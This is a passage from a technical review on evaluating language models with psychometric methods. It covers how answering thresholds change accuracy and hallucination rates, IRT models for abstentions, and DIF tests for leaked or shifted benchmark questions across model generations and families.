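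Other published schemes award different points but lead to the same decisions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give 1 − t points for a correct answer and −t for an error. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer scores 0.15 and an error scores −0.85. Kalai and colleagues give one point for a correct answer, nothing for an error and t points for an abstention. Subtracting t from each of these scores gives Terven and colleagues' scheme, and dividing the resulting scores by 1 − t gives the version with the penalty L.

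Some human exams penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT and GRE, and OpenAI notes that their instructions state the penalty. Most benchmarks give a language model no information about penalties, so its threshold for answering rather than abstaining depends largely on its training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), training methods that reward correct answers, penalise errors and allow abstention build a fixed risk tolerance into the model. A developer who changes the penalty between two releases may therefore change the threshold without changing the model's knowledge.

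This example holds knowledge fixed. A model faces 100 questions and has confidence 0.9 in its answers to 40 of them, 0.5 in its answers to another 30 and 0.1 in its answers to the last 30. Its confidence is calibrated, meaning it is right on 90% of the first group, 50% of the second and 10% of the third. The table shows its expected results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Accuracy when answering |
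|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 51 | 19 | 30 | 39% | 73% |
| 0 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100% | 54% |

The model knows the same things in all three rows. If the rows were successive releases, though, a company could announce that accuracy had risen by 18 points, and a critic could reply that the hallucination rate had risen from 6% to 100%. In the opposite order, the same rows would seem to show a large drop in hallucination with a modest loss of accuracy.

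Changing the threshold also produces DIF on a benchmark that counts abstentions as wrong. Between the first and last rows, the chance of a correct answer stays at 90% on the easiest 40 questions, but rises from 0 to 50% on the middle 30 and from 0 to 10% on the hardest 30. A test for DIF would probably flag many of these questions, even though neither the questions nor the model's knowledge has changed.

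Terven and colleagues point out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain when it is unsure but cannot ensure that the model accurately estimates its chance of being right. A real model with poor calibration could make more errors at the same confidence threshold simply because it had become more confident.

### The shifting denominator of the hallucination rate

In the table, the denominator of the hallucination rate falls from 64 questions at a threshold of 0.7 to 49 at 0.3 and 46 at 0. The mix of questions also changes. All 30 questions of medium difficulty are counted at 0.7, but only half of them are counted at 0.3 and 0, because the model guesses the rest correctly.

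A change in knowledge can shift the hallucination rate as much as a change in behaviour. Suppose a new generation keeps the threshold of 0.7 and remains calibrated, but has more knowledge. Its confidence is 0.9 on 80 questions, 0.5 on 10 and 0.1 on 10. It answers 80 questions, gets 72 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 8/28, or 29%, against 6% for the older model. Yet both models follow the same rule for when to answer, and 90% of the answers each gives are right.

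The general relation is

hallucination rate = v(1 − s)/(1 − vs)

where v is coverage, the share of questions answered, and s is accuracy when answering. If s stays fixed below 1, the rate rises with coverage and reaches 100% when the model answers everything, however accurate it is. A model that answered every question and got 99% right would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) avoids this problem by using "hallucination rate" to mean the error rate, as OpenAI does, so the denominator is the same set of questions for every model. The error rate still depends on the threshold, and rises from 4% to 46% in the table.

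Calculating the hallucination rate only on questions that both models failed would also give them the same denominator. However, adding another model to the comparison would change the set, and the set would leave out the questions on which the generations differ most. A fixed set of questions with no answer, such as questions about invented people, would be more stable, but it would only show how models behave on that kind of question.

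Equal accuracy does not make two hallucination rates fully comparable either. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave responses matching the reference description for 38.8% of the entities tested. It classed 30.0% of Llama's responses and 58.7% of Gemma's as hallucinations, so Llama abstained about 31% of the time and Gemma about 3%. *KGHaluBench* treats the equal 38.8% figures as evidence of equally broad knowledge. Under the threshold model, however, Llama's knowledge is probably somewhat broader, because it would have got some of the questions it abstained on right if it had answered them.

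Judging whether an abstention was justified is difficult because it requires knowing what the model would have answered. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) treats each decision to answer as a prediction that the model knows the answer, and finds that this difficulty is resolved when the methods being compared start from the same model. This is presumably because the starting model's answers show what it knew. A base model and its post-trained version meet that condition, but two generations pre-trained separately do not.

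### Comparing models at the same coverage

The three rows of the table come from a single curve. If the analyst ranks the answers by confidence and keeps only the top 40, 10% of those are wrong, whichever threshold the model used. Comparing models at the same coverage therefore removes the effect of the threshold.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* using two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of them right. The first has the lower error rate across all questions (0.05% against 8%), and the second the higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also get 99% right if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

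They also point out that withholding answers at random lowers the error rate without improving any decision. In the table's last row, withholding half of the answers by coin toss would leave 27 correct and 23 wrong. The hallucination rate would fall from 100% to 32%, although the coin toss is unrelated to the questions. Withholding the 50 least confident answers would leave 41 correct and 9 wrong. Comparing the two methods at the same coverage shows the benefit of good abstention, which leaves fewer than half as many errors.

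For methods that start from the same model, Zhang and colleagues split the risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong, into three terms:

risk = r_0/v − G_ans − [(1 − v)/v] G_dis

Here v is coverage and r_0 is the share of wrong answers when the starting model answers everything. G_ans is the number of wrong answers the new method corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of the questions the new method abstains on that the starting model got wrong, so it measures how well the method chooses which answers to withhold.

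With a threshold of 0.7 in the example, r_0 is 0.46, v is 0.4 and G_ans is 0. The model abstains on 60 questions, 42 of which it would have got wrong, so G_dis is 0.7. The formula gives a risk of 1.15 − 1.05 = 0.10, which matches the 10% of answers that are wrong in the table's first row. If the model withheld answers at random at the same coverage, G_dis would be 0.46 and the risk would be 46%.

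This split helps show what a post-training step did. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most of one abstention method's advantage came from better answers. The split is harder to interpret across generations. An analyst could use the older model as the starting model, but G_dis would then count the questions that the newer model declined to answer and the older model got wrong, and the newer model might have known some of those answers.

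Matched coverage also requires a confidence score for each answer. Outsiders can compute one for open-weight models, but companies do not always release the probabilities that their models assign to answers. If a model has only one published result, the analyst can still match coverage by lowering the other model's, as Zhang and colleagues do for models trained to abstain.

### Psychometric models for omitted answers

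Psychometricians have several ways to handle exam questions that pupils leave unanswered, and the main distinction is whether the missing answers are ignorable. They are ignorable if a testing agency gives each pupil a random selection of questions, because the gaps are then unrelated to ability and the analyst can estimate ability from the remaining answers. If pupils instead skip questions they expect to get wrong, the gaps are related to ability and are non-ignorable. Bacci and Bartolucci (2014), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, give penalties for wrong answers as a typical cause.

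Abstentions by language models are non-ignorable for the same reason. Dropping them makes a cautious model look more able than it is, because only its confident answers remain, while counting them as wrong makes it look less able. Bacci and Bartolucci cite earlier work showing that both methods bias the estimates and lead to unfair comparisons between people.

A response tree divides each response into two steps. The test-taker first answers or omits the question, and if it answers, the answer is right or wrong. Each step has its own IRT model. The first depends on the test-taker's tendency to omit questions, and the second depends on its ability. These two traits can correlate, so omissions can be used as evidence about ability. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (Guo and Xu, 2019) uses such a correlation for data from PISA, the international school survey, and treats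 questions that pupils did not reach separately from those they chose to skip. Similarly, a language model that uses up its allowed output before answering can be distinguished from one that chooses not to answer.

A weakness of the basic tree is that, for a given ability and tendency to omit, it treats the decision to answer as independent of whether the answer would be right. Two models with the same traits would be equally likely to withhold an answer to a given question, even if only one of them would get it right. Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018), in *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, object that this assumption contradicts the idea that people omit the questions they expect to get wrong.

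The nominal response model treats "correct", "wrong" and "abstained" as three unordered categories. For a test-taker with ability θ, the probability of category k is

P(k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k)/Σ exp(a_h θ + c_h)

where the sum covers all three categories. It can show, for example, that abstentions are most common among models of middling ability. But with a single trait, two models with equal knowledge and different thresholds have the same predicted abstention rate, unless the analyst lets the abstention parameters differ between groups. The model also has a built-in proportionality, since raising c_k for abstention removes correct and wrong answers in the same ratio. A higher answering threshold would remove mostly wrong ones.

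Kreitchmann and colleagues' own model is closer to the threshold account. In it, the test-taker either believes that one of the options is correct or is in a "don't know" state. The tendency to omit matters only in the "don't know" state, where the test-taker either omits the question or guesses.

Suppose a language model believes the right option on 50% of four-option questions, believes a wrong one on 10% and is in the "don't know" state on 40%. In that state, it omits the answer 80% of the time and otherwise guesses at random among the four options. It therefore gets 52% of all questions right and 16% wrong, and omits 32%. If post-training lowers its tendency to omit from 80% to 20%, it gets 58% right and 34% wrong, and omits 8%. The error rate more than doubles even though the model's beliefs stay the same.

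This statistical model fitted responses to mathematics and physics items from TIMSS Advanced 2015, another international school survey, better than a response tree or a conventional model that counted omissions as wrong. Countries whose pupils often omitted mathematics questions also tended to omit physics questions, which suggests a habit that does not depend on the subject. Developers' post-training could give a family of AI models a similar habit, though the school data cannot show this.

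The simulations by Kreitchmann and colleagues also showed that the tendency to omit answers becomes harder to estimate as ability rises. Able test-takers are seldom in the "don't know" state, so they have few chances to omit. Likewise, an AI benchmark that newer models nearly always pass would provide little evidence about their willingness to abstain.

### Testing the ability part and the abstention part

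Bacci and Bartolucci's model is well suited to invariance tests because it has separate item parameters for answering and for being correct. In slightly changed notation, its two equations are

log odds of a correct answer = α_j θ − β_j

log odds of answering = γ_j θ + κ_j ω − δ_j

The trait ω (omega) is the general willingness to answer. Ability also appears in the second equation, because more able test-takers tend to be more confident in their answers. Item j has a difficulty β_j for answering it correctly and a separate difficulty δ_j for attempting it.

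An analyst can use the likelihood-ratio method to test which part of an item has changed, letting one set of parameters at a time differ between generations. Freeing α_j and β_j in this way tests the ability part, and freeing γ_j, κ_j and δ_j tests the abstention part. Each part needs its own anchor, since newer models may have learned to avoid a question whose factual difficulty has stayed the same.

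If a developer trains a new generation to decline questions about election results, δ_j will rise for those questions while β_j stays the same. The analyst can still use those questions to compare knowledge across generations, but not abstention. A leaked question would probably show DIF in both β_j and δ_j, because the model is right more often than its general ability predicts and more confident in its answer.

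A general shift towards abstaining would appear as a change in the average of ω. If the test conditions affect every generation alike, this change is impact, a real difference in willingness to answer. But the conditions may affect some generations more than others. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) measured how a change of prompt affected the log-probability of the option "Unknown" in the later layers of three model versions. The average increase was 13.9 in an instruction-tuned version, 4.7 in the base model and 0.63 in a version trained with reinforcement learning. If such a shift affects all questions about equally, item-by-item tests will not detect it, and the estimate of ω will reflect the prompt as well as the model.

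Fitting two-part models takes many test-takers. Özdemir (2026), in *Estimability before accuracy*, simulated a 20-item test with 15% of the answers missing. The software produced a usable response-tree solution in at most 5% of runs with 40 test-takers, compared with 97% to 99% of runs with 200. Generating the data from the tree itself did not fix the problem. These figures rule out fitting a separate model to each generation of a single model family.

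Language models allow a simpler approach that would be awkward with pupils. Evaluators can ask the same model each question twice, once requiring a best guess and once allowing it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues' proposed instructions already cover both cases, because they state how errors and abstentions will be scored. The forced answers provide data on knowledge alone, and evaluators can check those items with an ordinary test for differential item functioning (DIF). To study abstention, they can match models on their forced-answer scores and test whether newer ones abstain more on particular questions. The main risk is that the instruction to guess changes the answer itself, or that a heavily trained model declines to answer anyway.

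For multiple-choice questions, the probability that a model assigns to the correct option gives similar information without a second run. Takayama and Shimizu note that many companies do not expose these probabilities. They also warn that a probability measured right after the question may differ from the chance that a reasoning model will answer correctly after working through the problem.

### When a trend survives partial invariance

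When only some items measure two groups in the same way (partial invariance), analysts can still compare the groups' averages if they can identify those items. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) tested this with simulated survey data for two groups whose true averages differed by 0.2. Four of the eight items had shifted by up to 0.5 for one group, and the four unchanged items served as anchors. A model that held only the anchors equal across groups recovered the true difference under nearly all conditions. The plain average of the eight items and a model that held all of them equal both gave biased estimates. The anchors were unchanged by design, which nobody can guarantee for a public benchmark.

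An analyst who cannot tell which items changed may still be able to determine the direction of a trend from a limit on the total effect of DIF. If the newer model has no more ability than the older one, the impact sum cannot be positive, so any expected gain must come from DIF. An expected gain above this limit therefore means ability rose.

For uniform DIF, a shift of d logits changes the chance of a correct answer by at most tanh(d/4), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The change is largest when the chance moves from below 50% to equally far above it. For d = 0.8, the maximum is 19.7 percentage points. If at most 20 of 100 items shifted by at most 0.8, DIF can explain no more than 3.9 points of a gain in the overall score. Part of a 6-point gain would then be real, but DIF could account for all of a 3-point gain. If every item could have shifted by 0.2, the limit would rise to 5.0 points.

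These limits apply to expected scores, so an observed gain must exceed them by more than sampling error, which can be several points on a test of 100 questions.

Without a limit on the size of the shifts, the analyst can assume the worst. If 20 questions may have leaked and the older model got half of them right, perfect answers from the newer model would add 10 points. A total gain of 15 points would still indicate higher ability. To reason this way, the analyst needs only a list of suspect questions and confidence that the others did not change.

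The direction of DIF can also help show whether the model itself changed. Leaks make questions easier for newer models, so they cannot explain a fall in the score. If abstentions and test conditions are comparable, a decline in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of a real change than a rise of the same size.

Some methods assume approximate invariance, in which every item may shift a little but the shifts centre on zero. Wallin and Huang describe a Bayesian version that gives the DIF effects a normal distribution with a small variance. If independent shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, their average over 100 items has a standard deviation of 0.03, or about 0.75 points on a test where models score around 50%. If every item shifted by 0.3 logits in the same direction, scores would change by about 7.5 points. These methods therefore depend on the assumption that shifts centre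 on zero, which is doubtful when developers train successive generations towards the same benchmarks.

A model that gets a share c of questions right and abstains on a share a would score between c and c + a if it had to answer every question, as long as being told to do so did not alter its other answers. On SimpleQA, o4-mini would therefore score between 24% and 25%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half of the questions, would score between 22% and 74%. The change in knowledge could be anything from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 50.

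The loss is possible only if the newer model would have been right on no more than about 6% of the questions it declined to answer. Above that, it would have scored higher than o4-mini if both models had been made to answer every question, despite its lower published accuracy.

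## Simulation studies with small and clustered sets of models

Nobody knows the true difficulty of a question on a real benchmark, so researchers can't check how far off an estimate is. In a simulation, they choose the difficulties and the models' abilities, generate right and wrong answers from an IRT formula, and run the usual estimation software on those answers. They can then compare the estimates with the values they chose. They can also make every question work the same way for two groups of models, so that any DIF they then detect is a false alarm.

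### How many models the software needs

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used language model benchmarks and simulated answers under three common IRT models. They compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions:

- Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a distribution of ability, usually a normal curve, and finds the item parameters that best explain the answers, averaged over that distribution.
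- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters, and their spread shows the uncertainty.
- Variational inference replaces those draws with a simpler approximate distribution, which is faster to fit.
- A neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator trains one network on the models and another on the items to predict the answers.

Classical tools such as marginal maximum likelihood can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable tools can give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there are few models or when the models' abilities are far from normally distributed. An analyst with a large benchmark and few models may therefore have no tool that is both feasible and reliable.

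*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers too few to recover item parameters well. As a check, they recommend fitting the IRT model to the real answers, simulating new answers from the fitted parameters, refitting the model to the simulated answers, and comparing the two sets of estimates.

With even fewer models, the estimates can be implausible. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a classical recommendation of at least 200 test-takers for the two-parameter model, but fitted it to 15 AI models. The fit did not converge and gave abilities from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, where most values normally lie between −3 and 3. The ranking of the AI models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.986). *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) drew random pools of 4 to 12 models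 and compared each pool's diagnoses of individual questions with human labels. The accuracy of one IRT method dropped clearly with pools of four or six.

Model rankings are more reliable than estimates of question parameters because benchmarks have far more questions than models. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, uncertainty in a model's ability fell with the square root of the number of questions, while uncertainty in a question's parameters fell with the square root of the number of models. Halving the error in question difficulties therefore takes four times as many models. Repeated runs reduce the noise in each model's answers but do not increase the number of models, so five models run 100 times each still count as five.

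Bulut's own simulation looks more reassuring. It covered 15 language models in six scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools, prompts and retries. With about 27 or 54 of the 90 possible combinations of model and scaffold, the estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. Bulut's formula had no discrimination parameters, so it needed less data.

Difficulty estimates can correlate highly with the true values and still have errors large enough to matter for DIF. The true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, so a correlation of 0.96 leaves a typical error of about 0.4 logits. This is about the same size as the ETS boundary between negligible and moderate DIF, an odds ratio of 1.53. An analyst who estimated difficulties with this precision separately for two generations would see differences of that size on many unchanged questions.

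Clustered abilities can also make a question's difficulty hard to estimate. Suppose a set consists of six weak models with an ability of −2 and six strong ones with an ability of +2. All the strong models answer a question correctly and all the weak ones get it wrong. If the question's discrimination is 2, difficulties of −0.5 and +0.5 explain this result equally well. More questions would not help, because estimating the difficulty more precisely would require models with abilities between the two groups.

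### Error bars for neural IRT

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the pseudo-Siamese estimator, PSN-IRT, and applies it to 12 models and 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. PSN-IRT estimates four parameters for each question: difficulty, discrimination, the chance of a lucky guess, and a ceiling on how often even the best models succeed. With one answer from each model, each question has at most 12 right-or-wrong answers from which to estimate all four. The network receives only an identifier for each question, so it can't use the wording to make up for the small number of answers.

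Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested how stable the difficulty estimates were by retraining on random subsets of the questions. The new estimates correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with those from the full set. Every run used answers from the same 12 models, so the test does not show how much the estimates would change with different models. The 12 models were also clustered by design, with eight high-performing models and four much weaker ones.

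PSN-IRT gives single values with no margin of error. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, uses a Laplace approximation after training to add one. The approximation places a bell curve around the fitted values, and the curve is narrow if small changes to those values would make the fit much worse. The method does this only for the last layer of each network, and it estimates the uncertainty in ability as if the items were known, and vice versa.

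Mandujano Reyes checked the result on answers not used in the fit. When only ability varied, the predicted chances of a correct answer were off by about 5 to 7 percentage points on average. When difficulty and discrimination varied together, the error was 18 to 26 points, and more data did not reduce it. Holding discrimination fixed reduced the error to about 8 points, so the final method does this and gives no uncertainty for discrimination. It therefore can't distinguish real non-uniform DIF, which is a change in discrimination, from noise.

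The main result of *Laplace-PSN-IRT* is that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models could be confidently ranked, which seems too pessimistic. The data included 29,309 questions, so the sampling error of a model's accuracy is at most about 0.3 percentage points, and a gap of more than one point between two models is unlikely to be chance. Bulut found that abilities estimated from only 500 coding tasks were very precise, with a typical standard error of 0.14 logits. The wide intervals in *Laplace-PSN-IRT* are probably due more to the approximation than to the models.

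### False DIF from tests of several abilities

The usual DIF tests match models on a single score. If a benchmark measures two abilities and the generations differ in their mix of the two, unchanged questions can appear to have changed.

Suppose a benchmark has 80 history questions and 20 arithmetic questions, all with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0. History and arithmetic are separate abilities. Each question depends on only one of them and works the same way for older and newer models. The newer models have improved mainly at arithmetic.

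An older model with ability 0 in both subjects has an expected total of 50. A newer model with an arithmetic ability of 1 gets 73% of the arithmetic questions right, so it has the same expected total only if it gets 44% of the history questions right. Mantel–Haenszel would match these two models. On each arithmetic question, the newer model's odds of a correct answer are 2.7 times the older model's, which gives a Δ of about +2.4. With enough models, ETS's rule would put all 20 arithmetic questions in category C (large DIF). The history questions would have a Δ of about −0.5 and fall in category A.

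An analyst might conclude that the arithmetic questions had leaked. Matching the models on their arithmetic scores instead would remove the DIF. If the benchmark had 50 questions of each kind, the same calculation would give +2.4 for arithmetic and −2.4 for history, and the analyst could just as easily blame the history questions.

This DIF is real if the benchmark is meant to measure only historical knowledge, because the arithmetic questions then distort the comparison. If the benchmark is meant to measure both subjects, the questions are sound and the DIF is false, since the newer models have improved at part of what the benchmark measures. Willingness to answer can affect scores in the same way as arithmetic ability, so a change in the answering threshold can look like DIF.

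Even within one subject of a real benchmark, a single ability can be a poor summary of models' performance. Takayama and Shimizu fitted a separate IRT model to each MMLU subject because different subjects may measure different abilities. The estimated discrimination was zero for 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions, so estimated ability does not help predict whether a model will answer those 121 correctly. The same was true of 5 of the 193 questions on high school government and politics.

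Model families can also differ in which questions they get right. Takayama and Shimizu plotted models' average scores on government and politics questions against their estimated ability. Models with similar average scores fell into several bands, one of which consisted mainly of models derived from Mistral. The bands nearly merged when the average gave more weight to questions with higher discrimination. Takayama and Shimizu caution that the merging follows from how the method estimates ability, so it isn't evidence that the families respond alike.

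### False DIF from related models

Developers often fine-tune one base model into dozens of versions, which tend to make the same mistakes. If a DIF test counts each version as an independent test-taker, one quirk of the base model looks like a pattern across many models.

Suppose there are 100 older and 100 newer models, all with the same total score. Each group contains five families, and each family consists of 20 fine-tuned versions of one base model. All the models in a family give the same answer to one question. Three of the five older families and four of the five newer ones get it right, so the counts are 60 and 80 out of 100. The Mantel–Haenszel statistic is 8.6, above the 5% cut-off of 3.84. With only one model per family, the counts are three and four out of five, and the statistic is zero.

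Even partial agreement among related models can produce many false alarms. If the correlation between their answers is only 0.2 after matching on total score, each group of 100 models carries about as much information as 21 independent ones. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would then flag roughly 37% of unchanged questions, or about 370 out of 1,000 instead of 50.

Public leaderboards contain this kind of duplication. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and found that they included only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of base family and size. It treats the redundancy as harmless for item parameters, but not for statistics that count models. As evidence that its item estimates are precise, it reports a correlation of 0.992 between difficulties estimated from two random halves of 500 models.

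That figure shows that the estimates are precise for this mix of families. A random split puts models derived from the same base model in both halves, so the halves would agree closely even if each family had its own item difficulties. Splitting the models by base family or release date would better test whether the difficulties carry over to new models.

Analysts can treat each model family as one unit when they calculate uncertainty, but this works poorly with few families. Bulut found a similar problem with scaffolds in a simulation. The 95% intervals for combinations of model and scaffold that had not been run contained the true ability only 82% to 92% of the time, which Bulut attributes to having just six scaffolds.

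### Synthetic test-takers in RIDE

Researchers who have too few models can also generate artificial test-takers. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewrites mathematics questions to make them harder for language models. To get the difficulty estimates the system learns from, they began with 35 models' answers to 2,000 questions.

The researchers considered 35 models too few for accurate IRT estimates, so they added 400 synthetic test-takers. A neural network trained on the 35 models' answers generated 200 of them. The researchers drew the other 200's answers at random, matching the rate at which the real models got each question right. Adding the synthetic test-takers slightly improved predictions of held-out answers. But all 400 derive from the same 35 models, so treating the 435 as independent would make standard errors roughly 3.5 times too small. The technique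 is therefore unsuitable for a DIF test.

The estimates also can't show whether the questions work the same way across generations, because each question has a single difficulty fitted to all 35 models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to Gemini-2.5-flash. Testing invariance would require estimating the difficulties separately from older and newer models and comparing them question by question. A high correlation between the two difficulty rankings would not establish invariance, because the correlation would still be about 0.97 if 40 of the 2,000 questions leaked and each moved 1,000 places towards the easy end.

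### Comparing frontier generations with a handful of models

A comparison of frontier models may include three to five from each generation. With three in each, even the most extreme result on a question, where every newer model is right and every older one is wrong, has a p-value of 0.10 on Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small groups. With five in each, the same result has a p-value of 0.008. That is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a standard correction for multiple tests lowers the cut-off to 0.00005. No result on a single question could then be significant, even before matching the models on ability.

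An analyst would need about 150 independent models per generation to have an 80% chance of detecting DIF at the boundary of category C. This assumes that models get the question right about half the time, that their abilities are known and that there is no correction for multiple tests. Using answer probabilities could reduce the number somewhat. When Takayama and Shimizu's simulations started with 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. That advantage depends on the probabilities being less noisy than single answers, and many frontier models don't provide probabilities.

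There is a similar shortage of models for linking old and new versions of a benchmark. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found that some links rely on only six or seven shared models.

A frontier comparison therefore has to get its statistical power from the number of questions. Suppose an analyst suspects in advance that 50 questions have leaked, and has estimated their difficulty using a large and varied pool of older models. From those estimates and a new model's performance on the rest of the benchmark, the analyst predicts that the model will get about 25 of the 50 right. If it gets 40 right, the excess is more than four standard deviations, which is strong evidence from a single model that the 50 questions have become easier relative to the rest.

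The analyst would still not know which of the 50 questions had changed, or whether a leak was the cause. A gain in the particular ability those questions require would produce the same excess, so the analyst also needs unpublished questions on the same topics. The finding would apply only to the model tested. To extend it to a whole generation, the analyst would need results from other developers' models, because several versions of one base model would mostly repeat the same evidence.

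## Item-by-item studies of public leaderboards

A frontier generation includes only a handful of models, but public leaderboards hold question-by-question answers from thousands of open ones. Several studies from 2026 apply DIF tests, factor analysis and IRT to these answers. Most compare model families, languages or kinds of model, and few compare generations directly. They are still relevant to trends across generations, because two generations can differ in data and post-training in the same ways that two families do.

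### Near-tied models from different families

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, asked whether two models with almost equal scores would keep their order on a benchmark reduced to questions that work similarly for different model families. They used existing answers to five benchmarks: MMLU; MMLU-Pro, a harder version; BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), difficult reasoning tasks; HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage; and WinoGrande, which asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. Depending on the benchmark, there were 1,267 to 14,042 questions and complete answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models.

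The researchers assigned models to five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) by searching for those names in the models' identifiers. To limit duplication, they kept at most five models per family from any one owner (the account that uploaded them). They then split the owners into two halves, using one half's models to choose the questions and the other's to test the choice, so that one owner's collection of similar models could not influence both.

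In the first half, they fitted this equation to every model and question:

log odds of a correct answer = η + b + δ

Here η is the contribution of the model's abilities, b is how easy the question is, and δ is the family effect, the advantage or disadvantage that remains for a family on that question. The five δ values for a question add up to zero. If the highest is +0.5 and the lowest is −0.3, the question's DIF score is the difference between them, 0.8.

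The equation includes η because a test of several abilities can produce false DIF when models are matched on one total score. Zheng and Yang allowed for between 8 and 128 dimensions of ability. They chose the number by how well the equation predicted held-out answers, without using the family labels. An adjustment this flexible can also remove real family effects. If all Qwen models share a quirk, one of the dimensions may represent it, and δ will then understate the family effect.

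Next, they grouped the questions by subject or task and by easiness, and kept the half of each group with the smallest DIF scores, using three rounds of purification. They weighted the remaining questions to restore each group's original share of the score, so the shorter test had the same mix of subjects and roughly the same difficulty as the full one. They used it to score models from the other half of the owners, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. The final rankings contained 204 to 673 models per benchmark.

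Any half-length test reorders some pairs of closely ranked models by chance, so Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random tests from each benchmark as a baseline. Each random test had the same length and mix of questions as the low-DIF test.

The overall rankings barely changed. Kendall's τ between the full and low-DIF rankings was .900 to .948, which means that about 95% to 97% of model pairs kept their order. The table shows the results for pairs from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point of each other.

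| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF test | Reversed on random tests (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random tests reversed as large a share of pairs as the low-DIF test did. The MMLU-Pro figure is close to the 50% expected by chance. Across the wider set of all MMLU-Pro pairs within five points of each other, the low-DIF test reversed 23.6% and the random tests reversed 4.5%.

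WinoGrande showed no excess reversals and so no sign of a family effect, but one would be harder to detect there. Even using a random half of its questions reverses a third of its near ties, probably because it has only about a tenth as many questions as MMLU or MMLU-Pro.

The four positive results held up when Zheng and Yang also matched the random tests on discrimination, left out any one family, or changed which models represented each owner. The size of the effect is less certain, because with a different method of adjusting for ability, the excess over the random tests fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BBH.

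Part of the excess is also unrelated to comparing families. Near-tied models from the same family but different owners also changed places more often on the low-DIF test, by about 10 points over the baseline on each of the four benchmarks. This matters to anyone following one family over time, because Zheng and Yang's name matching counts Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as the same family, so some of these pairs probably cross generations.

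A reversal does not show that the low-DIF order is correct. Suppose model A scores 60.4% on a full benchmark and model B scores 60.0%. On the low-DIF half, A scores 59.0% and B 61.0%, so on the other half A must score 61.8% and B 59.0%. The near tie comes from two larger differences that almost cancel, and someone has to decide which half better represents what the benchmark should measure. Even on a benchmark of 10,000 questions, a newer model's lead of under one point is weak evidence that it is better, because a different selection of equally reasonable questions could reverse the lead.

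### What a family effect can and cannot establish

Zheng and Yang estimated the family effects separately in each half of the owners. The two sets of estimates agreed more than expected by chance on all five benchmarks, so the effects are not just noise. The typical correlation between the halves ranged from .308 on HellaSwag to .589 on BBH. Of the questions in the top fifth for DIF in one half, 31.5% to 38.5% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. The effects replicated even on WinoGrande, which had no excess of reversed pairs, so a benchmark can contain stable DIF without such an excess.

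*RankLLM* (2026), which introduces a way to weight questions by difficulty, reports a similar result. It found that each model family has its own pattern of which questions are harder, that this pattern persists as the models get larger, and that size mainly changes overall accuracy.

However, both halves of Zheng and Yang's data probably contain descendants of the same few Llama and Qwen releases, so agreement between the halves can't show that the next Llama model, trained from scratch on new data, would have the same effects.

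Zheng and Yang also examined whether the questions' content could explain the effects. From each benchmark they took 50 questions with high DIF in both halves and paired each with a low-DIF question of the same kind and similar difficulty. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labelled all 500 questions for ten features, such as quantitative reasoning, wordplay and negation, without knowing which questions had high DIF. No feature met the criteria set in advance. The largest difference was in spatial or temporal content, which one model found 9.6 percentage points less often in the high-DIF questions. The other model found a difference of only 0.8 points. The search was coarse, and no human experts checked the labels, so a narrower feature could still explain the effects.

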